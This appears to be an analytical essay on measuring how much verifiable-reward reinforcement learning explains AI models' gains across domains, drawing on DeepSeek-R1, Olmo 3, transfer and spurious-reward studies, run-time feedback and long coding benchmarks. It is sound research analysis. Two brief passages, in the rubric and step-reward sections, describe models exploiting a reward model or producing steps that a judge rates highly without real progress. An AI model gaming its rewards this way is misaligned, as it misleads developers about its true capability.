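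Mathematics also gained more than other subjects before o1 existed. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studied chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an ordinary model to write out its steps. The paper collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Writing out steps added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. The average score across these three categories rose from 45.5 to 56.9, while the average across all others rose from 56.1 to 56.8. The estimator above would give an effect of 10.7 points here, even though prompting involves no training.

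"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from this prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The models had already seen worked solutions in training, so the tests don't isolate the effect of prompting. But part of the difference between o1's gains in mathematics and elsewhere probably comes from writing out its reasoning at length, whatever role checking answers played in its training.

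### Points and log-odds

The size of a gain depends on the scale. A rise from 90% to 95% is 5 points and a rise from 50% to 60% is 10 points, but in log-odds the ranking reverses:

log(0.95/0.05) − log(0.90/0.10) = 2.944 − 2.197 ≈ 0.75

log(0.60/0.40) − log(0.50/0.50) = 0.405 − 0 ≈ 0.41

If accuracy went from 50% to 60% in the treated domain and from 90% to 95% in the control, D (the treated gain minus the control gain) would be +5 in percentage points but −0.34 in log-odds. The same data would therefore give estimated effects of opposite sign on the two scales. The control has the larger gain in log-odds because its rise halves the errors, while the treated domain's rise removes only a fifth of them.

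The parallel trends assumption has the same weakness. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that if the assumption holds for an outcome in levels, it will generally fail in logs, and vice versa. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the assumption holds on every increasing scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes. Random assignment would ensure that condition, but companies did not choose domains for RLVR at random.

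Item response theory supports measuring gains in log-odds, because a given rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. A one-unit rise takes the success rate from 50% to 73% on one task and from 90% to 96% on an easier one. But a benchmark score averages over many tasks, some of which may be faulty. If a fifth of the questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores about 80%. A rise from 75% to 79% is then a gain of 0.23 in log-odds on the full benchmark, but on the sound questions alone it is a rise from 93.75% to 98.75%, a gain of 1.66.

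Ceilings also limit what extra reasoning can add. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had models answer questions immediately and then again after reasoning. If A is the accuracy of the immediate answers, c the share of wrong answers that reasoning corrects and o the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

gain = c × (1 − A) − o × A

With c at 40% and o at 5%, reasoning raises a score of 50% by 17.5 points and lowers a score of 90% by 0.5 points. A researcher comparing the two changes might conclude that the model reasons well in one domain and badly in the other, although c and o are the same in both.

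Results near the ceiling are close to what this formula predicts. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, which a program can check exactly. On four tasks where Gemma4-31B already scored almost perfectly, turning reasoning on made essentially no difference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) had models judge other models' answers. In ordinary chat, the judge was right both with and without reasoning in 93% of cases, which left little room for improvement. A small gain in a domain like this provides almost no evidence about whether reasoning training would help with harder tasks there.

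### Open models before and after RLVR

With open models, researchers can test the same model before and after one stage of training. Without that stage, the weights would not have changed, so the scores would have differed only by chance. The change in each domain's score therefore measures the stage's effect without assuming parallel trends.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its base model V3 Base with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The developers supplied no worked solutions at this stage, so the result is strong evidence that rewarding correct answers can produce large gains. It is less certain that the model learned to reason from scratch, because V3 Base may already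 have been trained on outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed languages and was hard to read. For the final R1, DeepSeek started with a small set of readable examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues published scores for the intermediate versions, which allow a comparison of two stages. In one, rewards came from automatic checks, with a small bonus for keeping to one language. The last stage combined automatic checks with rewards from a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Each cell shows the gain in points, with the gain in log-odds in brackets:

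| Test | Automatic checks | Preference rewards added |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +15.0 (0.68) | +1.7 (0.10) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | +1.7 (0.36) | +1.9 (0.55) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +6.0 (0.25) | +1.3 (0.06) |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | +10.4 (0.60) | +5.2 (0.26) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | +5.7 (0.23) | +25.5 (1.46) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | −3.8 (−0.20) | +16.7 (1.35) |

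On average, the automatic checks raised scores more on the two mathematics tests than on the two chat tests, while the last stage raised them more on the chat tests. This holds in both points and log-odds, so the choice of scale cannot explain the reversal. The reversal also shows that chat scores could change a great deal once a reward targeted them. The scale does matter within the first column, where AlpacaEval gained more than MATH-500 in points but less in log-odds.

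The gain in factual recall is surprising, because the automatic checks mainly rewarded reasoning. The fine-tuning just before reinforcement learning may partly explain it, since it left the model at 17.8% on SimpleQA, compared with 30.3% for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning may have restored access to facts that the fine-tuning had disturbed, so part of the gain may be recovery. Evaluations of job-training schemes face a similar problem, because people often enrol after an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway.

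The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and training stages of its Olmo 3 models as well as the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model before RLVR, after 750 steps of it and, in the later version 3.1, after 2,300 steps:

| Test | Before | 750 steps | 2,300 steps | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +7.4 |
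| OMEGA (mathematics) | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | +8.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | +1.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | +33.7 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | +1.2 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | −6.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | −9.5 |

The largest gain was in following precise instructions, such as a word limit, which a program can often check. Programming improved little, although code is also easy to check. Factual recall fell, unlike in R1, so the two models don't show a consistent effect of RLVR on factual knowledge.

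These results show why a control group can mislead. If we take AIME as treated and AlpacaEval as the control, D is 7.4 + 9.5 = 16.9 points, and more than half of that comes from the fall in the AlpacaEval score. Difference-in-differences treats this fall as a trend that mathematics would have shared without RLVR. But only further training happened between the tests, so the fall is an effect of training and violates the no-spillover assumption. The estimated effect on AIME is therefore just its own gain of 7.4 points.

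### Data and practice that came with the checks

A before-and-after comparison of a training stage measures the combined effect of everything in that stage. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the stage included a way to check answers, a collection of suitable problems and about 5.3 million attempts at them (16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps). Nobody gave a matching model the same amount of practice in law, or the same mathematics practice without a useful reward.

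Software engineering is a partial exception because it is checkable but received less of this training. Guo and colleagues write that they did not apply reinforcement learning to it on a large scale because its tests take so long to run, and that R1 was only slightly better than V3 at it. This supports Wei's condition that checks must be fast. But slow checks also mean fewer attempts, so the result is equally consistent with the amount of practice being what matters.

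The choice of training data can produce the same pattern across domains without reinforcement learning. The Olmo team trained two versions of a base model on 100 billion tokens each. Both training sets contained web text, to which the team added question-and-answer and instruction data for one version, and mathematics, code and reasoning examples for the other.

| Training mix | Mathematics | Code | General questions |
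|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |

With mathematics as the treated domain and general questions as the control, D is 33.3 + 6.6 = 39.9 points, and the choice of data produced all of it. A developer who added mathematical data and introduced RLVR in the same release could easily attribute the data's effect to the check. The data may also include the effects of earlier checks, since some of Olmo's reasoning examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, and the team used Python programs to remove wrong answers from one set of examples.

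### Gains from reasoning at length

Answer length, which grew as R1-Zero trained, is also part of the bundle. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports that in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), a test of when models reason too much or too little, extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but does little for simple factual questions. Factual answers are often easy to check against a key, so checkability alone doesn't predict where reasoning helps. Whether a problem divides into steps seems to matter too.

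Yang and colleagues measured the gain from reasoning in 13 subject areas of MMLU. One of their 15 models, QwQ 32B, is a reasoning model, and Qwen 32B is an ordinary model of the same size from the same family. The table gives the gain from reasoning over an immediate answer, in points:

| Subject | Average of 15 models | Qwen 32B | QwQ 32B | QwQ minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.0 | 13.9 | 22.7 | 8.8 |
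| Physics | 11.5 | 8.8 | 16.9 | 8.1 |
| Biology and medicine | 0.5 | −1.1 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Law | −0.9 | −2.3 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| History | −1.4 | −2.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Political science | −3.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

In most models, reasoning helps greatly in mathematics and not at all in law. In the last column, however, the benefit of reasoning rose more in law than in mathematics. If QwQ was trained mostly on mathematics and code, as early reasoning models were, this is some evidence against the view that training on checkable answers helps only in domains where answers can be checked.

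It may also be an artefact. QwQ's immediate answers were slightly less accurate than Qwen's overall (77.7% compared with 79.5%), and a larger drop in law would inflate its gain there. The measured gain in mathematics may instead be too small, because "immediate" answers may include some reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models often continue reasoning after being told to answer directly. In four models, compliance was lowest in science, technology and mathematics, at 0.3–36.4% on one measure.

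*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) tries to separate length from training more directly. It uses a second model, the guider, to steer a target model's choice of words without changing the target's weights. The target then checked and corrected its own work in mathematics, science and programming. So a model can have some capacity for long reasoning before anyone rewards it for using it, although the guider's own training may have contributed to the result.

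### Rubrics and model judges

Since 2025, developers have extended reinforcement learning to work that has no answer key. A common method uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, and a language model usually judges whether an answer meets them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns these judgments into a reward, which in its simplest form is:

reward = Σ(wᵢ × cᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. For a question about a headache, the rubric might give 5 points for asking about other medicines, 3 for naming warning signs and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 0.7. RLVR is the special case where the only criterion is correctness.

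A rubric makes a task more verifiable by several of Wei's criteria, because it gives many answers quick, graded scores. It is less certain that those scores track real quality. The same risk applies to DeepSeek's preference rewards, which don't use a written rubric for each question. Guo and colleagues used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training could teach the model to exploit the reward model. They also built that reward model from comparisons in which DeepSeek-V3 judged answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the 16.7-point gain on Arena-Hard may partly reflect a close match between the reward and the test.

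These methods weaken the original comparison because writing and medicine are no longer reliable controls. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites several attempts to build rewards for creative writing alone. Rubrics have also changed training in the treated domains. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also reports that combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than either alone.

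The spread of rubrics offers a second comparison, with a later treatment date. If rewards matter, writing and medicine should improve faster, as chat did in R1's last stage, once developers start using rubrics there. Mathematics would be a poor control because it continues to receive RLVR and now receives rubrics as well. A better design would compare developers who adopted rubrics for a domain at different times, with human experts grading the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Otherwise, the same judge's mistakes may affect both the training and the test.

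The benefit of reasoning in a domain can change with training, as it did in medicine. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model built from Gemma-4-31B-IT, with separately trained reasoning and non-reasoning versions. On the hard part of HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against rubrics, reasoning raised the original Gemma's score by only 0.85 points. After the medical training, the reasoning version scored 9.61 points higher than the non-reasoning version. On four multiple-choice medical tests, however, the non-reasoning version improved more. A study that used only those tests would have missed the growing benefit of reasoning in medical conversations, as would a study that tested only the original Gemma.

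## When training in one domain improves another

RLVR lowered Olmo 3's chat scores, so training in one domain can change results in another. It can also improve them, so a model may be strong in one domain because developers trained it in a different one. QwQ's gains in law may be an example. In a regression that scores law low on verifiability, such gains would count as evidence against verifiability as a predictor, even if they came from training on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

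This spillover also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose RLVR on mathematics raises the mathematics score by 20 points and the law score by 8, and nothing else changes between the two tests. Difference-in-differences with law as the control gives 20 − 8 = 12 points, although the true effect on mathematics is 20. If a share s of the trained domain's gain spills over to the control, then:

estimated effect = (1 − s) × true effect

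Here s is 0.4. A control that gains as much as the trained domain (s = 1) would make the training look useless, and a control that the training harms (s below zero) would make the training look more effective than it is.

### Three kinds of practice

Outsiders can't measure s for commercial models, but researchers can train an open model in one domain and test it in others. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with 7 billion weights, using mathematics, code or logic puzzles. The table gives the change in average score, in points:

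| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |

The true effect of mathematics training on mathematics is 25 points. The difference-in-differences estimate would be about 12 points with puzzles as the control and 28 with code.

Some of this spillover probably comes from learning to give answers in the form that the scoring program expected, rather than from better reasoning. The puzzle score averages two tests, one about who is lying and one with logic grids known as zebra puzzles. After code training, the base model's score on the liar puzzles fell from 17.9% to 13.9%, while its zebra score rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. The instruct version, which already followed instructions well, started at 31.5% on the zebra puzzles and gained only 0.6 points from code training. Mathematics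 training raised the instruct version's puzzle average by 4.9 points, compared with 13.4 for the base model.

Li and colleagues also show that a model's score can depend heavily on the prompt template, the wording around a question. They trained the instruct model on liar puzzles and then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 73.2% when the test used the training template and 1.8% when it used another. A cross-domain change of a few points is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless the researchers have ruled out formatting as the cause.

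### Learning by reward and by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's solutions. Besides mathematics, the reasoning tests covered science, programming, planning and medicine. The non-reasoning tests included conversation and following instructions.

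| Tests | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports 60.0 for reinforcement on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0. More than half of the gain on these four tests comes from the planning test, where scores rose from 10.7% to over 65% with either method. That rise again looks partly like a formatting effect. On the other three tests, reinforcement added an average of 9.5 points and imitation added 0.9.

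With the non-reasoning tests as the control, difference-in-differences would give a mathematics gain of 18.6 points for reinforcement and 46.7 for imitation. Imitation would look far better for mathematics, even though it raised the mathematics score by less, because it lowered the non-reasoning scores so much.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement strengthens answers the model already produces, so the rest of its behaviour changes little, whereas imitation shifts its writing towards another model's style. When asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model filled its output with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which belong in a worked solution.

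The experiment doesn't isolate the value of checking answers, because Huan and colleagues used the answer key in both methods. For imitation, they used it to keep only the larger model's correct solutions. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) reported a similar split in models trained to find counterexamples that a program could verify. The models improved on four other mathematics benchmarks with reinforcement but not with imitation.

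### Which domains benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these experiments in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with automatic rewards in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation, where the model predicts what a program will do without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six.

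Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained in another domain. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables without training in those domains, although the larger model made modest gains on tables. Cheng and colleagues suggest, without having measured it, that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science well, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out what the models had already learned.

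Difficulty could also explain much of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, easier tests gained more from training in other domains than harder ones, and the tests with the lowest starting scores gained almost nothing. Domains that pretraining covered poorly also tend to have low starting scores, so we can't tell from six domains whether coverage or difficulty matters more.

Two 7-billion-weight models that other teams had trained on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6% on a new set of zebra puzzles, while a model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%. The scoring gave partial credit, so filling in a ten-object grid at random would score about 10%. The mathematics models probably scored lower than that because they failed to return a readable grid, which would make their scores weak evidence about whether training on mathematics improves logic.

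Cheng and colleagues also gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after training. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. On AIME problems, the smaller original model caught up at 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, the trained models solved problems that the originals did not, so reinforcement learning may build new skills when the original model has fewer relevant ones to strengthen. But the larger original model never caught up on AIME, so familiarity with the type of problem isn't the only influence.

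Work from 2026 confirms that spillover is common, but shows that it can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained models on six domains and found that an even mixture beat training on any single domain in every domain tested. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. The reverse did not hold, since gains in open-ended writing required a reward model and levelled off when an automatic check supplied the rewards.

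Training on chat with a different reward improved mathematics nearly as much, which makes it harder to credit a gain in mathematics to a mathematics check. The models in that experiment had 3 to 8 billion weights, fewer than the larger model in Cheng and colleagues' study, so the experiment doesn't extend the evidence to the scale of commercial systems.

### Code as training text

Spillover can start in pretraining, before anyone uses a check. *To code, or not to code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared small models pretrained with and without code and found that code also improved their reasoning in ordinary language.

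*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) suggests one way this could happen with tool calls, the structured requests that a model writes to operate another program. Tool calls consist largely of braces, colons and short names in quotation marks, which are common in code and rare in prose. A small model whose pretraining text is 65% code therefore assigns these characters a high probability from the start. Code also contains many examples of the rules these characters follow, such as closing every bracket.

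This explanation covers only structured output, but it shows a weakness in measuring data abundance by counting documents about a domain. There may be few documents about an office task that requires filling in a database, yet training on millions of programs can still improve AI's performance on it. Software would then partly explain AI's performance at office work, through the data it provides rather than through checks.

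### Rewards from a coin toss

The experiments so far show that training on a check improves several domains, but they don't show how much of the improvement depends on the check being right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the check. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the same problems with different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500:

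| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss is a control for the check, because the problems and the practice stay the same but the reward no longer carries information. By this comparison, correct rewards account for 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all 29.1 points would have seemed to come from the check.

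Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, however, gained little from uninformative rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues concluded that such rewards bring out behaviors learned in pretraining, which differ between model families. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python while solving a problem, without running it. Before the extra training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with uninformative rewards, the share of answers containing Python rose to about 90% or more.

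This habit can't explain the whole gain. The model's original score was 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%. If it had written Python in every answer and each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The coin toss produced a gain of 21.4 points, so something else must also have improved.

Random rewards can change a model's behaviour even though they favour good and bad answers equally. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model. If the limit is 20%, the algorithm stops raising the probability of a word fragment once it has gone from 5% to 6%. A fragment at 90% can't rise by 20%, so it never reaches the limit. Over many random updates, behaviour that was already common can displace rare behaviour.

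### Objections and replies

One objection is that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, strengthens the objection. Without any training, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with coin-toss rewards did.

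A more serious objection is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's rate was zero on a benchmark released after the model. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse.

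Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this objection. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But memorised answers and useful habits could both contribute, and newness is not the only difference between long arithmetic expressions and competition problems.

Other researchers doubt the clipping explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes their argument that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains from random rewards. They argue instead that stronger models, including some outside the Qwen family, benefit because they make fewer mistakes for those rewards to reinforce. The review describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

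### What pretraining has to supply

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether pretraining determines what a check can achieve. The researchers applied the same reinforcement to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training, using newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Early versions barely improved, even with correct rewards. Versions from later in pretraining improved with correct rewards, but random rewards remained weak. After the model had moved on to a more selective, task-focused mix of text, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

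Two of the saved versions both started at 3.5%. When trained with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A benchmark score therefore can't substitute for a measure of how well pretraining has prepared a model to learn.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the change of text, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version had been trained on only about 0.1% more text, yet it gained an average of 13.7 points on one set of answers, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version. On the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The size of the gain evidently depends heavily on the kind of text a model has read, not just the amount.

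The best runs scored much higher than these averages, and one reached 80%. But the averages are a better guide to what random rewards achieve without a check. Each condition had 16 runs, and picking the best one by its test score uses the correct answers to select a model, which is itself a training-time check.

These experiments support the idea that a check works better when pretraining has prepared the model for the task. The evidence that spillover between domains depends on coverage is weaker, because Cheng and colleagues inferred coverage and Mao and colleagues studied only arithmetic in this comparison. To test this directly, researchers could add text about one neglected domain to pretraining, train on a different domain's check, and measure whether the spillover into the neglected domain grew.

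If preparation does determine what a check can add, data and checks complement each other, as the low success rates in Gleam suggested. A regression can allow for this with an interaction term, the product of the two predictors:

success = a + b₁ × checks + b₂ × data + b₃ × (checks × data)

The effect of adding checks is then b₁ + b₃ × data. Suppose checks add 5 points where data is scarce and 51.5 where it is plentiful. These were the best-run gains of the two versions that started at 3.5%. If 80% of a study's domains have plentiful data and checks are equally common in both groups, a regression without the interaction would estimate the effect of checks at about 42 points. With plentiful data in only 20% of domains, the estimate would be about 14. Two careful studies could therefore get different estimates of how much verifiability matters only because they covered different domains.

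## Feedback during the work and checks at the end

Most of the rewards described so far arrive once, after the model has finished an answer. Programmers get feedback much earlier. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, points to the line it can't translate. Tests show which functions give wrong results, and logs record what the program was doing when it failed. Ratings of verifiability usually combine this feedback with the final pass or fail result, although the two can improve performance in different ways.

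A final check matters most in training. At run time, it helps only if the agent can see the result and try again. Feedback during the work matters most at run time, because the agent can fix a mistake before building on it. This feedback can also help in training, because the model practices reading errors and revising, and more of its attempts succeed and earn a reward.

The same tests can provide both feedback and a final check. A developer might run a thousand tests once, at the end, to judge the agent's work. If the agent can also run them whenever it likes and see which ones fail, they give it feedback as it works.

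### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the agent notices every error and retries the step once with the same odds, each step has only a 1% chance of failing both times, and the chance of success rises to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

A final check is less efficient than feedback on each step. An agent that learns only that the whole result is wrong has to start over, and it needs up to six attempts for a better than 90% chance of success. That takes about 26 steps on average, compared with 11 when it can correct each step. With 100 steps, an agent that has to start over would need about 38,000 attempts on average to succeed once, while one that can correct each step would still have a 37% chance in a single pass.

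This gain requires decomposability as well as feedback, because the agent must be able to redo one step without disturbing the others. If fixing an error in the third step means redoing everything after it, noticing the error helps much less.

The combination can easily be mistaken for an effect of verifiability. Suppose one model attempts 200 such tasks, and 100 of them come with tests that it can run. In 80 of those 100, it can catch and fix errors step by step, so it succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 20, the tests check only the final result and the model has one attempt, so it succeeds 35% of the time, as it does on the 100 tasks without tests. The average is 79% with tests and 35% without. A regression on verifiability alone would show an effect of 44 points. A reader might take this as evidence that training on checkable tasks works, even though the model's weights are the same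 throughout and the tests don't improve its success rate on the 20 tasks where they check only the final result.

The result also depends on how many errors the agent notices. If it catches a share d of them and retries each of those steps once, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × d × 0.9. The last column below shows the time horizon in steps, which is the number of steps at which the chance of completing the task drops to 50%.

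| Errors caught | Success per step | Success over ten steps | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 7 |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% | 12 |
| Nine in ten | 98.1% | 83% | 36 |
| All | 99% | 90% | 69 |

Catching half the errors doesn't even double the horizon, while catching all of them multiplies it by about ten.

### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

Developers face the same choice when they design rewards. They can base the reward only on the final result (an outcome reward) or score each step separately (a step reward, often called a process reward).

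Outcome rewards give the training algorithm little information about which steps were wrong. In the ten-step example, a failed attempt contains about 1.5 wrong steps on average, so an algorithm that makes every step in a failed attempt less likely also discourages about 8.5 correct ones. Over many attempts, training still favors correct steps on average, because an attempt with a correct first step succeeds 39% of the time and an attempt with a wrong one never does. With 100 steps, the 39% falls to about 0.003%, so almost every attempt would fail whether or not its first step was correct.

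Outcome rewards also require some successful attempts. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, only about 6 in a million ten-step attempts earn an outcome reward, whereas 30% of the steps would earn a step reward. Feedback at run time can reduce this problem without step rewards. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, 2.8% of attempts succeed without corrections and 39% succeed if the model can catch each error and retry once, so about 14 times as many attempts earn a reward under the same final check. An experiment that adds run-time feedback during training therefore changes how much the model can learn from the training-time check.

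The drawback of step rewards is that someone has to judge the steps, and they may reward a sensible-looking step that leads to a dead end or reject a strange one that the solution needs. A model can also learn to produce steps that the judge rates highly without getting closer to an answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics without step rewards, so they aren't always necessary, but it could already solve some of the problems at the start.

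### Greenblatt's estimates

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt sees the largest drop in performance between tasks that the AI can check itself and tasks that only the developer can check. He estimated that 50% time horizons on easily checked software tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of 4, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible.

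Greenblatt estimated the horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026, for an AI with roughly the budget a human would need. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. These are one researcher's estimates, and the range is very wide.

He attributes the advantage to run-time feedback. The AI writes a set of tests, then spends a long time improving its solution against them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. By the arithmetic above, catching every error and retrying once lengthens the horizon about tenfold, and allowing a second retry lengthens it about tenfold again. Feedback could therefore explain a factor of 20 without any difference in training, provided the AI catches nearly all its errors.

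The factor of 20 also reflects more than verifiability, because Greenblatt applies it to tasks that are both easy to check and need few new ideas. His own trials suggest that the second condition matters a great deal. On two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was also easy and cheap to check, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. That task involved improving something already well optimised, and the agents were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them. Three projects can't establish much, but all three were easy to check, so ease of checking can't explain the difference.

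### One long task or many short ones

A reply to Greenblatt's post objected that such projects may be many short tasks. It proposed measuring a project's length by the smallest T for which any number of people could complete it if each worked on it for only T hours. Someone rebuilding an existing program can pick one failing test, see what the original program does, write the missing piece, and run the other tests to make sure nothing else broke. A person with a few days could therefore make progress without understanding the whole project. By this measure, the horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week, not months or a year.

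If the objection is right and the tasks go well mainly because they are easy to hand out in pieces, more training on automatic checks won't bring the same success on projects that are hard to divide. Greenblatt broadly agreed, and accepted that the horizon could well be only a few days under the alternative definition. But he said that an AI with a one-week horizon by that definition could still have a large practical effect, because many projects can be divided if labour is cheap enough.

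METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Rebuilding a program falls somewhere between this kind of debugging and solving a batch of unrelated problems, because the pieces have to fit together but the tests show whether they do.

Training could also make models better at projects that can be divided into short tasks. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* suggests that developers probably train models on more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and a fixed computing budget covers more of them. Models would then be best at short tasks, and would do better on projects that can be split into them, even without feedback.

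### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) introduces a benchmark of very long coding tasks that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The 25 programs include file utilities, encryption tools and software for biologists.

The feedback is about as good as an agent could have. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program on any input and see the output, so it can write its own tests. It also gets documentation, example tests, and a tool that scores its work against the visible tests without ending the session. The final check uses hundreds or thousands of tests per program, and the agent never sees about a third of them. The new program's output has to match the original's exactly on every test.

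The best-known result is from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, just short of the benchmark's standard for success. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. The results date from around the benchmark's full launch in June 2026, and newer models may do better.

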